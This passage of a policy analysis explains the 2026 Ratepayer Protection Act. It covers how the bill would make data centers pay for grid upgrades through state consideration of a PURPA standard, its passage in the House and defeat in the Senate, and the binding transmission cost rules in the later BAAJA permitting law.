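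If the upgrades cost only $600 million, the ordinary rate brings in about $158 million a year, far more than the upgrades' annual cost of $60 million. The Act's text allows a regulator to conclude either that the ordinary rate already meets the standard, or that the ordinary rate pays for the existing system and the data center owes the $60 million on top.

The Act also does not stop a state from charging more than the incremental cost, because PURPA lets states adopt rules that differ from its standards. This protects households where upgrades are cheap, because they would lose the savings from pooling if a state capped charges at the incremental cost.

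The standard covers the cost of equipment but not the cost of buying more electricity. If a state adopted only the federal standard, everyone could still end up paying for higher power costs, which Oregon's regulator dealt with separately.

### Which upgrades are "necessary to serve" one customer?

Suppose the $2.5 billion consists of $200 million for a substation and line that only the data center uses, $800 million for lines in the wider network, and $1.5 billion for a power plant. It is easy to decide who pays for the substation. The data center does, because it is the only reason to build the substation.

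The incremental cost of the network lines is harder to determine. The utility may have planned to replace the aging lines in four years anyway. In that case, the data center makes the utility spend the $800 million sooner, and the incremental cost is roughly four extra years of charges, or $320 million. But the utility needs the new lines now to serve the data center, so a regulator that emphasized the word "full" could charge the data center the whole $800 million.

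Whether a data center pays for a new power plant can depend on when it connects. If a utility has 600 megawatts to spare, a 500-megawatt data center can connect without a new plant. When an identical one arrives a year later, only 100 megawatts are left, and the utility has to build a plant. On a literal reading of the Act, the second data center pays for that plant and the first pays nothing toward it, though both use the same amount of power.

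If several customers arrive together, a literal test might charge none of them. For example, four data centers could sign up at once, and the utility could build a large plant to serve the group. If the utility would still need the plant after any one of them canceled, no single data center made it necessary. The GRID Act's annual certificates have the same flaw.

Oregon's growth formula avoids this problem by assigning costs to whole customer classes instead of linking each plant to one data center. But the federal standard refers to a particular customer's upgrades and payments. A state could adopt a class-wide formula under its own law and argue that it has the same effect, but one data center might then pay for another's upgrade.

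Regulators also need to know who uses the equipment, and utilities hold most of that information. The federal standard would not have given Oregon's commission the details it lacked in the dispute over the Hillsboro substations.

### Capacity prices and shared transmission

The largest cost the standard could miss is the higher price of capacity in PJM. The text does not require a data center to cover a higher auction price, because that price is not the cost of an upgrade. In the earlier example, a data center could pay for all of its own equipment and still owe nothing toward the $146 million a year that the higher price cost other customers.

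Another obstacle is that PURPA's retail standards do not apply to wholesale sales, in which electricity is sold for resale. A state regulator could still use its own authority to assign data centers a larger share of the capacity charges that reach retail customers. But it could not use the new standard to change the auction price or to charge a data center in another state.

The standard's reference to generation upgrades may also have little effect in states that restructured their electricity systems, because utilities there generally buy power instead of building plants. The financial assurance clause is written for upgrades that the utility makes, so it does not fit a plant that another company builds to sell power into a regional market.

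The bill addresses transmission costs only in part. It names transmission upgrades, but FERC would still set the wholesale rates that utilities in several states may pay for shared lines. The bill does not give a state regulator any new power to refund customers in a neighboring state.

### What a duty to consider requires

State regulators would have had one year after enactment to begin considering the standard, or at least to set a hearing date, and two years after enactment to decide. The bill added no fine for delay, but a regulator that missed the second deadline would have had to consider the standard in a utility's first rate case to begin more than three years after enactment. Many utilities go several years between rate cases, so if the bill had become law in October 2026, a slow state might not have decided until the 2030s.

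PURPA requires the regulator to give public notice, hold a hearing and decide whether the standard would advance the law's purposes, which are energy conservation, efficient use of utilities' equipment and fair rates. The decision must be in writing, based on the evidence from the hearing and available to the public.

The regulator may find that the standard is not appropriate. It may also decline to adopt a standard it finds appropriate, but then it must publish its reasons. The federal government can't overrule the decision simply because it disagrees, and the Ratepayer Protection Act tied no money to the decision. Riley and Van Drew's FAIR Data Act would have gone further by making some Energy Department help depend on whether a state protected against cost shifting.

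For the household in the example, the state's decision could be worth $32 a year while the data center stays and $125 a year if it leaves. The federal bill guaranteed that the state would make a decision, but it didn't guarantee either amount.

In *H.R. 3628, as reported by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office assessed a different bill that would also add to regulators' duties under PURPA. It expected the bill to raise regulators' administrative costs slightly and impose no mandate on private companies. The Ratepayer Protection Act has the same basic structure. A data center would owe nothing under it until a regulator or a self-governing utility adopted the standard.

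The procedure could still help consumer advocates. Any customer of an affected utility has the right to take part in its rate cases and see relevant information that other parties have, subject to the regulator's rules. Anyone taking part can also demand that the regulator consider a PURPA standard without waiting for the deadline. If a customer contributes substantially to the approval of a position related to one of the standards, the utility may have to pay the customer's legal and expert fees, unless the state has another way to fund consumer representation. Data center companies are customers too, so they would have the same right to take part and argue against the standard.

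City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives that set their own rates would consider the standard themselves, so the organization making the decision may also be trying to attract the data center. A cooperative's members own it, which gives its board a reason to protect them, but no outside regulator would have to check the board's estimate of the cost.

PURPA's standards do not apply to a utility until it has sold more than 500 million kilowatt-hours to retail customers in a year. A 100-megawatt data center running at 80% of its peak uses about 700 million a year, so serving one would bring a small cooperative under the law. But the threshold is based on sales from before the previous calendar year. If the data center opened in January 2028, the cooperative would not have to consider the standard until 2030, after it had already built the equipment to serve the data center.

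### The exemption for states that had already acted

The deadlines would not have applied to a utility if, before enactment, the state had put the standard or a comparable one into effect for that utility, the regulator had held a proceeding to consider doing so, or the legislature had voted on such a standard. The exemption would have applied even if the regulator or legislature had rejected it.

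The bill does not define "comparable" or name anyone to decide what qualifies. AEP Ohio's tariff has a minimum payment and an exit fee, but it may not recover the full incremental cost of equipment if a data center leaves early. Ohio could argue that the tariff is comparable because it has the same purpose, or that the proceeding itself was enough, whatever terms came out of it.

The exemption applies to each utility separately, so AEP Ohio's case would not necessarily excuse regulators from considering the standard for Ohio's other utilities. A legislative vote could exempt several utilities at once. Oregon's POWER Act, for example, covers more than Portland General Electric, so the legislature's vote might exempt other utilities whose cases the commission has not finished.

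Some earlier PURPA standards allowed this kind of exemption only for recent actions. Under the 2005 standard on time-based rates, a proceeding or vote counted only if it had taken place in the previous three years. The Ratepayer Protection Act had no such limit, but this would have made little difference at first because regulators approved most of the existing large-load tariffs in 2025 or later.

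The exemption would have mattered most in the states with the most data centers, since many of them had already held proceedings. Virginia's regulator, for example, created a class for Dominion's large customers in 2025 but postponed deciding how to divide power plant costs. The new federal deadlines might not have made it decide. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a shift already under way in the states, Howland reported.

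An exemption from the deadlines would not have removed the separate right of anyone in a rate case to ask the regulator to consider a PURPA standard. An advocate in Virginia or Ohio could apparently still have forced a decision, although the regulator could have relied on its earlier findings if they met PURPA's requirements.

### The record of earlier standards

PURPA's history gives some idea of what a duty to consider can achieve, but the law does not provide a current count of how many states have adopted each standard. Regulators had to report their decisions to the Energy Department only until about 1989, long before Congress added standards in 2005 on subjects such as time-based rates and credit for customers' own solar power, and in 2021 on electric vehicle charging and cutting electricity use when demand is high.

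An adoption count would also be hard to interpret. A state that already credited customers for solar power before 2005 would look like a success for the federal standard, even though it had acted on its own. To measure the effect of the duty, a researcher would need to find states that changed their rules because of the federal proceeding. A state that considered a standard and adopted a different rule would be even harder to classify.

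The record of the oldest standard is a reason not to expect too much. In 1978, Congress gave regulators a federal standard for charging each customer class what it costs to serve. But CoBank's history of the industry dates a more explicit shift toward that principle to the early 1990s, after factories had closed and left other customers to cover their costs. Regulators and utilities are still arguing about whether data centers pay their share.

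Time-based pricing has a similar history. The 1978 list included rates that vary by time of day, unless they were not worth the cost of metering. In 2005, Congress added a standard calling for utilities to offer every class of customer time-based rates and suitable meters. Better meters may explain part of the new interest, but Congress would have had less reason to order a second round of hearings if the first had made such rates common.

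The duty may still be useful despite these examples. A hearing can bring out evidence about a utility's costs, and a regulator that has to explain its decision in writing may find a weak position harder to defend. The duty is likely to have the most effect where the regulator is undecided and someone is prepared to argue the case. A state determined to attract data centers with low prices can hold the hearing and still refuse.

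### Headlines and official claims that went beyond the text

Several headlines and press releases described the standard as if it were binding. The headline of Hale's TechRadar article, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026), left out the states' right to refuse. Hawkins's BGR article, *This New Data Center Bill Would Do More* (2026), went further, with a full headline that ends "Than Just Make Energy Bills Go Down". The act does not require energy bills to fall. At best, it would prevent some future increases in states that adopted the standard.

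The sponsors often described the bill accurately and exaggerated its effect in the same document. *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026) says that states would have to "consider" standards, which it calls "recommendations", but also that the bill "ensures" that large customers pay. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans likewise published a summary of what the bill "recommends" next to his statement that it "ensures" companies will pay. The office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak (2026), a North Dakota Republican, wrote that the bill "directs utilities" to protect families, but it would do so only in places that adopted the standard.

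The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) also overstated the bill's scope. Its press release defined a large-load customer as any non-residential customer of 100 megawatts or more, although the committee had already narrowed the standard to data centers.

Consumer Reports correctly told readers the main point, that states could choose whether to adopt the standard. It also called the bill insufficient on its own but a useful step. That is fair, though the bill would have changed the least in states that had already held proceedings.

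Supporters also presented the bill as a way to write the White House pledge into law. House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* described it as codifying the pledge's principles, while Husted's office more cautiously referred to "key elements". The bill shares the pledge's promise that companies will pay for new equipment, and it adds a definition of who must pay and a requirement for financial assurance. But it omits the promises to bring new power supply, hire local workers and make backup generators available when the grid is short of power. Even in a state that adopted the standard in full, a company could draw all its power from existing plants, as long as the utility needed no upgrade to serve it.

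## The bill in the House and Senate, June to September 2026

Only three House members voted against the Ratepayer Protection Act. Members of either party had little reason to oppose it because states could refuse its standard. Two weeks later, Senate Democrats blocked the bill because, they said, states could refuse the standard. Leaders of both parties said throughout that data centers should pay for the equipment that serves them. They disagreed about whether it was worth passing a law that required states only to consider such a rule, and each party accused the other of putting the November elections first.

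### The April hearing

The House energy subcommittee discussed a draft of the bill on April 29. According to *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, Republicans wanted states to protect ratepayers through tariffs and long contracts, while Democrats wanted binding federal standards and more federal planning of the grid. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full Energy and Commerce Committee, said the White House pledge "isn't worth the paper it's written on". He called most of the bills at the hearing small steps in the right direction. Castor, who introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act with Evans seven weeks later, also thought the proposals fell short.

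Bob Latta of Ohio, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, cited LBNL's finding that growth in data centers has coincided with lower retail prices. The laboratory found that pattern everywhere except in PJM, which includes Ohio.

The utilities' witnesses said they already had ways to charge data centers for the costs they create. Nelson Peeler of Duke Energy described contracts that require an up-front financial commitment. Tom Falcone of the Large Public Power Council, which represents big publicly owned utilities, counted about 60 special tariffs across the states. Nick Myers, who chairs Arizona's utility regulator, said his state's agreements charge large customers the estimated cost of serving them, plus a little more to lower other customers' rates.

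Myers had more trouble with transmission costs. FERC regulates transmission, so the state receives the cost as a single number, and he cannot tell who caused it. The bill would have done little to change this.

After the hearing, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Lawmakers agree the data center boom shouldn't hurt ratepayers* that House members agreed on the aim but were far from passing a law.

### Companies and campaigners respond

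Microsoft endorsed the bill within days of its introduction in June, and Google called it "a positive step". Amazon said it supported "the idea". Meta, Oracle and xAI did not answer questions for *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* (Portuondo, 2026). The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, first said it was reviewing the text, but by the end of that week it supported the bill's approach. Its chief executive, Josh Levi, told Argus Media that the industry was committed to paying the full cost of its energy.

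Google, Microsoft and Amazon had little to lose from the bill. They had already promised in the White House pledge to pay for their upgrades, and the bill would have cost them nothing in a state that declined the standard. A uniform rule could also help companies that already pay for their upgrades, because their competitors would have to pay too. Google made roughly this argument when it said the bill would help ensure that other data center operators followed its lead.

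Environmental groups including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch urged House members to vote no. Food & Water Watch had worked with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez on their moratorium bill, and it wanted data center construction to stop until the country knew whether the industry could operate without harming people. In its statement, *So-Called AI Data Center "Ratepayer Protection Act" is Egregious Handout* (2026), the group called the bill a "fig leaf" that would do nothing about rising rates, water use or pollution.

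Food & Water Watch was right that the bill did not address water or pollution and did not guarantee anyone lower rates. Its use of the word "handout" is harder to defend, because the bill did not give data centers a subsidy, faster permits or priority in connecting to the grid. The group was also objecting to other bills in the same package, which it said would speed up construction.

On June 24, the subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote, which left no record of how each member voted. Pallone drew more attention that day by calling for a national moratorium on new data centers. Castor said she understood why, since towns in Pallone's state kept sending him resolutions against the centers, but she disagreed. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she said (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*).

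### The committee vote in July

The full committee began its meeting on July 20 with a new version that covered only data centers. The trade group stopped supporting the bill because of the change. Levi said the new version singled out his industry and left Americans "vulnerable to the costs associated with large load growth from other industries", Davidson reported. The American Iron and Steel Institute and Industrial Energy Consumers of America, whose members would no longer face the standard, endorsed the change. Microsoft and Google did not publicly withdraw their support.

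Levi had a point about other industries, but the change did not make the standard stricter for data centers. Davidson (2026), in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, noted that singling out data centers could give the companies grounds for a lawsuit. A lawsuit would probably have had to wait until a state adopted the standard, because it would take effect only through state decisions.

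On July 21, the committee approved the bill 52 to 0. Evans told members that the bill "does not impose a federal mandate" and that it offers states a standard to consider, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* (2026). The committee also approved five other grid bills, including Landsman's earlier proposal for a FERC conference on who should pay to serve large customers.

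Democrats voted for the bill but said it was too weak. Doris Matsui of California called it a "no-brainer" (E&E News, *Committee sets vote on data center, grid bills*), but told the committee it was "not enough" (*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery of Member Doris Matsui*, 2026). Tonko, whose own bill would have given FERC authority over data center connections, said Congress was not doing what was needed. Pallone softened his position on a moratorium, saying the country might need one if Congress failed to set adequate limits.

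### The House vote on September 16

Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had hoped for a full House vote before the August recess, but Republican leaders had not committed to one. The issue became more politically urgent over the summer. In a late August poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65% of respondents and 52% of Republicans said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

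President Trump opposed local resistance to data centers, writing on August 31 that communities that reject them will be "backwards and poor", according to *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026). The bill let Republicans respond to voters' complaints about electricity costs without opposing data centers, and they could present it as writing Trump's own pledge into law. Republicans in close races pushed their leaders to hold a vote, and many cosponsored the bill. It ended up with 35 Republican and seven Democratic cosponsors.

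The House debated the bill on September 15 and passed it the next day, 417 to 3. Leaders brought it up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority and bars floor amendments, so members who wanted a binding rule had to accept the bill as it was or vote against it. Pallone voted for the bill but called it "imperfect" and promised it was only the beginning of Congress's work on the subject.

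The three opponents were Democrats: Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois. Roll Call named them without giving their reasons. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) described all three as progressives and reported that some progressives had complained before the vote that the bill did not do enough to make technology companies pay. That is the most likely reason for their votes, but many Democrats with the same complaint voted yes. Ocasio-Cortez, who wanted to stop data center construction, was not among the three.

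After the vote, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the bill "guarantees hardworking American families won't foot the bill" for AI infrastructure (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). His claim contradicts Evans's accurate statement in committee that the bill imposed no mandate.

### Heinrich's objection on September 17

Senate Republicans' interest in the bill varied. In June, Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, said data center legislation was not a priority. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota thought FERC's recent orders to grid operators gave Congress "a little bit of a breather". Hawley wanted to pass the bill and block further data center development until it became law. By early September, Katie Britt of Alabama was saying Congress should turn the voluntary pledge into law (Everett, 2026, *Britt*).

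The day after the House vote, Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the chamber skip debate and a recorded vote if no senator objects. Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected, saying it was "not enough for us to tell states to consider making data centers pay", according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). He then asked the Senate to pass his own GRID Savings Act the same way, and Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected.

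### How the GRID Savings Act would work

Heinrich introduced his bill on August 3. It would hold very large customers to much the same rules that new power plants have followed for two decades, as he explained in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026).

The bill would give FERC authority over grid connections for customers with a demand of at least 150 megawatts. According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*, FERC would have to write a rule that assigns certain connection costs directly to the customer and makes it pay up front for upgrades to the wider transmission network. The customer could choose to build the equipment itself. It would also have to provide financial security to protect others if the project failed. The payment guarantee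 would hold even if the facility closed, according to the National Association of Counties' summary, *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*.

The rule would also require disclosure of the estimated and final costs, along with the alternatives considered. That could help state regulators, who often lack this information.

Heinrich's bill might let data centers recover what they pay up front for network upgrades. It ties its cost rules to those for power plants, and under FERC's standard rules for plants outside the regional markets, a developer that pays for upgrades usually gets the money back over time as credits on transmission charges. The committee's summary does not mention refunds. If FERC allowed them, other customers could end up paying for the upgrades, though the upfront payment would still give them some protection if the data center never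 opened. Schiff's bill ruled out refunds and credits.

Heinrich also wanted data center companies to help fund long-distance lines, which many customers share. A company could volunteer to fund part of a regional or interregional line and receive a right to transmission service in return. Its contribution could reduce other customers' costs but not otherwise change how the region divides them. If a company contributed $500 million to a $2 billion line, for example, the utilities would divide the remaining $1.5 billion under their usual formula.

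### What each bill covered

The two bills overlapped only on transmission. The table compares the version of the Ratepayer Protection Act that the House passed with Heinrich's bill.

| | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State regulators, which may decline | FERC, which must issue a rule |
| Customers | Data centers of 100 MW or more at one site or campus | Any nonresidential customer of 150 MW or more behind one connection point |
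| New power plants | Covered if the state adopts the standard | Not covered |
| Transmission upgrades | Covered if the state adopts the standard | Covered |
| Local distribution | Covered if the state adopts the standard | Not covered |
| Financial security | Required if the state adopts the standard | Required |
| Voluntary funding of regional lines | Not covered | Allowed, in exchange for transmission service |

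Heinrich's bill would have applied to large steel mills as well as data centers. But it measured demand at a single connection point, so campuses with several connections could use the same loophole as in the House's April draft. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, reports in *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill also kept an exclusion for Texas's main grid. This is a large gap because many projects are waiting to connect in Texas.

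The difference in coverage could affect what the household in the earlier example pays. The data center's upgrades cost $2.5 billion, with $1 billion for a substation and transmission lines and $1.5 billion for a power plant. Spreading the whole cost among customers would add $32 a year to the household's bill. The Ratepayer Protection Act's standard would prevent that increase, but only in a state that adopted it.

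Under the GRID Savings Act, the data center would pay the $1 billion for the substation and lines, but the utility could still spread the cost of the power plant among all its customers. If the data center also paid the ordinary rate and got no refund, that rate would fall to about $49 per megawatt-hour, and the household would save about $11 a year. If the power plant cost more than $1.75 billion, the household's bill would rise instead.

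Heinrich's bill would protect the household less if the data center left. The security would cover the substation and lines, but the remaining customers would have to pay for the power plant. The household's bill would be $75 a year higher than before the data center came, compared with $125 higher with no protection.

Neither bill would have made data centers pay for the higher capacity prices they cause in PJM. But the two bills did not obviously conflict, and Congress could have passed both. FERC could then have assigned the transmission costs that Myers found impossible to trace, and states could have dealt with the costs of power plants and local lines.

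### The argument over a duty to consider

Supporters of the Ratepayer Protection Act first argued that it was fair. Castor said in her *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026* that data centers should pay for the upgrades they need, and "not families, not farmers, not small businesses". Evans said much the same. Husted added that if voters came to believe every new data center raised their bills, communities would reject data centers and the country would fall behind China. Opponents of the bill agreed that data centers should pay, so fairness alone could not settle whether to pass it.

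The argument about state authority was stronger. States set retail rates and have chosen different ways to protect ratepayers. Castor pointed out that Minnesota makes data centers pay into a fund for saving energy and weatherizing homes, while Kansas rewards those that cut their use at peak times. Her bill would have left such rules alone, but the single federal rate for data centers that Landsman proposed could have overridden them.

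This argument is weaker against Heinrich's bill, because FERC already regulates the interstate transmission network and the GRID Savings Act would have left retail rates and power plants to the states. The bill would still have moved some authority to the federal government, because states have traditionally overseen how retail customers connect.

Supporters also argued that their bill could pass. It had cleared the House almost unanimously, while Moreno's objection had just stopped Heinrich's alternative. Husted told senators that if they approved the bill, it would go straight to the president. An amended version would have had to return to the House, whose members had already left to campaign when the Senate voted on September 30. Some Democrats wanted a stronger bill. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, had supported this one in June as "a good first step" while saying she would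 like Congress to go further.

Heinrich and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, replied that the step was too small to matter. Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". States were already free to adopt the standard, and many had their own rules. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill usefully showed bipartisan support for what states were doing, but that its direct effect would be "more limited".

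Heinrich and Schumer were right that the bill itself did not bind any company, though they slightly understated its requirements for regulators. But weakness alone is not a reason to block a bill if passing it does no harm and leaves room for a stronger one.

The better reason to block the bill is that a weak law can make a strong one less likely. If Congress passed it and told voters that it guaranteed their protection, as Johnson did, members would be under less pressure to return to the subject. But blocking the bill gave up a small, certain benefit for a chance at a larger one, so a senator's choice would reasonably depend on how likely a stronger bill was to pass.

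### The Senate vote on September 30

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, brought the bill back on September 30, as senators prepared to leave Washington to campaign. He needed 60 votes to end debate on a motion to take up the bill but got only 57, with 43 against, so the Senate never voted on the bill itself. Four Democrats voted to end debate: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The other 53 votes came from Republicans, so supporters needed three more Democrats.

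Husted told the Senate that the bill was "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices". At best, the bill would have prevented some future increases rather than lowered prices, though he may have been right that no other bill on the subject could become law that day.

### Charges of election-year motives

Thune said it was hard to explain the Democrats' votes except by a desire to "deny Republicans another win in an election year". Schumer called the legislation a "hollow messaging bill" and said Republicans did not really want to make data centers pay. Both charges have some support, but neither fully explains what happened.

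Republicans plainly saw electoral value in the bill. Evans and Husted were among the most vulnerable Republicans in their chambers, and Inside Elections rated both races toss-ups. Husted's opponent, the Democratic former senator Sherrod Brown, was attacking him for his past support of data centers. House leaders scheduled the House vote after members in close races asked for it. Thune held the September 30 Senate vote even though Heinrich's objection had already shown that Democrats might block the bill. Howland reported that ClearView's analysts had said it was unlikely to pass the Senate before the elections.

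The bill's text gives less support to the idea that Republicans wrote it for the campaign. The April draft already imposed only a duty to consider, so Republicans did not weaken a binding bill as the election approached. They had also consistently argued for leaving rates to the states. The main change, in July, limited the standard to the facilities voters were angry about, but it also answered objections from steelmakers and other manufacturers. Castor, a Democrat, had led the bill from its introduction, and she too faced a difficult race, in a redrawn district that Inside Elections thought leaned slightly Republican.

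Thune's best evidence against the Democrats is that nearly every House Democrat who voted supported the same text that most Senate Democrats refused to debate. The four senators who broke with their party also show that a Democrat could want more from the bill and still vote to proceed. Only Ossoff was defending a Senate seat that fall, so fear of losing one cannot explain the other three votes.

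But Senate Democrats had objected to the bill before the House vote. Van Hollen said in June that it left "significant gaps", and Heinrich introduced his alternative six weeks before the House voted. Heinrich also had a practical reason to wait. He told POLITICO that the GRID Savings Act would be a top priority if Democrats won the Senate and he became chairman of the energy committee, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

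The delay made little difference to households in the short run, because none of the bill's deadlines would have fallen before September 2027. Meanwhile, permitting reform was becoming another possible route. In June, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who was leading Senate talks on permits for energy projects, said data centers had not become part of those talks. By late July, Lee said concerns about data centers' energy use were coming up in conversations about permitting reform.

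## The permitting law of December 2026 and its data center provisions

On September 30, the day Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, four senators held a news conference at the Capitol about a much larger bill. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, became law nine weeks later. Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah had introduced it that month with Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Most of the bill concerned permits for energy projects, but it would also make AI companies pay their grid costs, according to Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*.

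### How the cost rules became part of a permitting bill

ACEG (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more transmission lines, lists the bill's official aim as reforming federal environmental review and permitting, "and for other purposes". The data center rules fell under that last phrase. Edwards (2026) reported in Newsweek's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the leaders of the Senate's energy and environment committees negotiated the text, which ran to nearly 500 pages.

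Combining the subjects gave each side something to trade. Republicans could get faster approval for pipelines and power plants, and Democrats could get it for the transmission lines that wind and solar farms need. Heinrich could also get a federal rule on data center costs instead of a request that states consider one.

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Democrats also won control of the House. No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign against the permitting bill, accused the bill's backers of rushing it through before the newly elected members took office.

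The Senate voted 70 to 27 in mid-November to move the bill forward. By the campaign's tally, the 70 included 21 members of the Democratic caucus. In September, three of them (Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock) had voted to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act, and the other 18 had voted against doing so.

Senators who had written their own data center bills split on whether to advance BAAJA. Tom Cotton and Richard Blumenthal voted yes. Josh Hawley, who wanted to take data centers off the grid, voted no, and Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff and Bernie Sanders were not among the 70 who voted yes. All of them wanted to keep households from paying data center costs, so the cost rules alone do not explain the split.

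On November 19, the Senate passed the bill 62 to 33. Fifteen Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted for it, and Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republicans to vote against it, Edwards reported. The senators had moved their text into an existing House bill, H.R. 2347, so the House only had to accept the Senate's version, which it did on December 1 by 249 to 176, a narrower margin than the 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act. Trump signed the law at the Interior Department on December 3, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

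Some descriptions of the new law overstated what it would do, as had descriptions of the Ratepayer Protection Act. The Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) said the law would "ensure" that new AI data centers do not raise electricity bills. The Associated Press's *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) was more accurate in describing a requirement that new data centers cover added electricity costs, though even that depends on which added costs the law includes.

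### Which customers and costs the law covers

The law applies to facilities that use their power for computing, including AI data centers, software-service facilities and cryptocurrency mines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). EconoTimes gives no size threshold for "eligible" customers, and Edwards refers only to large data centers. The threshold matters because state tariffs start as low as 20 megawatts, while Heinrich's own GRID Savings Act would have started at 150.

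The rule does not cover a steel mill that needs the same power lines as a data center. The Center for Data Innovation objected to the same gap in the Ratepayer Protection Act, and the objection is stronger against a law that sets binding charges.

A covered facility must pay all the transmission costs assigned to it, so the amount it owes depends on which costs federal regulators assign. The 500-megawatt data center in the earlier example needs $200 million of equipment that only it uses and $800 million of lines in the wider network. It would owe $20 million a year if regulators assigned it only the equipment, and $100 million a year if they assigned it both.

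Utilities must obtain financial guarantees or other funding from the operator before they build or upgrade anything for a covered facility. An operator that ends its contract or stops buying power may still owe its assigned grid costs. EconoTimes writes that leaving would "not necessarily" end the operator's responsibility. An operator might owe less if, for example, another customer took over the equipment, as Oregon's rules allow.

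EconoTimes reports that the law also bars utilities from charging other customers, including households, additional retail costs tied to these facilities. Without a restriction like this, the transmission rule could fail. If FERC raised the transmission charge to reflect the data center's costs and the utility spread that charge over all its retail customers, households would pay most of it.

Edwards, citing a fact sheet from Heinrich, reports that states "could" use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers, wording that leaves the decision to the states. If a utility collected more from a data center and its regulator did not adjust other rates, shareholders might keep the difference until the next rate review.

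Utilities must also report their electricity sales to data centers as a separate category. Published statistics usually count data centers as commercial customers, along with shops and offices, so researchers have had trouble telling how much each group uses. Separate figures would help them interpret state average prices, which cheap sales to data centers can pull down. But sales figures in kilowatt-hours would not show what a data center paid, so they would not end the argument over confidential contracts.

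The law requires the federal government to give technical help to communities evaluating data center proposals, according to Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), a defense of the law by a climate advocacy group. A town council may have no staff who can check a developer's estimate of jobs and power use.

### Which provisions are binding

The transmission provisions are binding. The law directs FERC to require data centers to pay, and gives it 90 days to propose rules. States cannot decline a FERC transmission rule the way they can decline a PURPA standard. This is the largest difference between BAAJA and the bill that failed in September.

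The retail provisions are harder to classify because the published accounts differ. EconoTimes presents the guarantees and the ban on shifting retail costs as mandatory. But Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) write in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that the bill would require utilities to charge data centers more for transmission, while a separate set of policies, the "Ratepayer Protection Floor", "could be implemented by states". The four work at Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that specializes in transmission policy.

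The two accounts can be reconciled. EconoTimes explains the retail ban as a way to make the data center pay the specified transmission costs instead of spreading them over other retail customers. On that reading, the binding part of the retail rule only extends FERC's transmission rule to household bills. Making data centers pay for anything beyond transmission, such as a new power plant, would depend on a state adopting the floor.

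BAAJA's terms on guarantees and departing customers closely resemble two clauses of the Ratepayer Protection Act. Those clauses looked binding when read on their own, but states could refuse them. If BAAJA borrowed them for its floor, states might be able to refuse them there too.

Congress also has limited power over state regulators. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld PURPA's requirement that state regulators consider federal standards, partly because states remained free to reject them. In later cases, the Court held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program. Congress could have written a binding retail rule by regulating utilities directly or expanding FERC's authority, but it could not have ordered state commissions to adopt one.

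The Senate has since passed a follow-up bill that would exempt some data centers from BAAJA's ratepayer protections, according to *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter against the bill. Data centers would benefit from an exemption only if the protections constrain them, but the transmission rule alone would be reason enough to want one.

It therefore appears that data centers must pay the transmission costs FERC assigns to them and that protection from other costs still depends largely on the states. Evergreen Action describes the retail safeguards as minimums that go beyond what many states do now. If so, stricter state rules, such as Oregon's growth formula, would remain in place.

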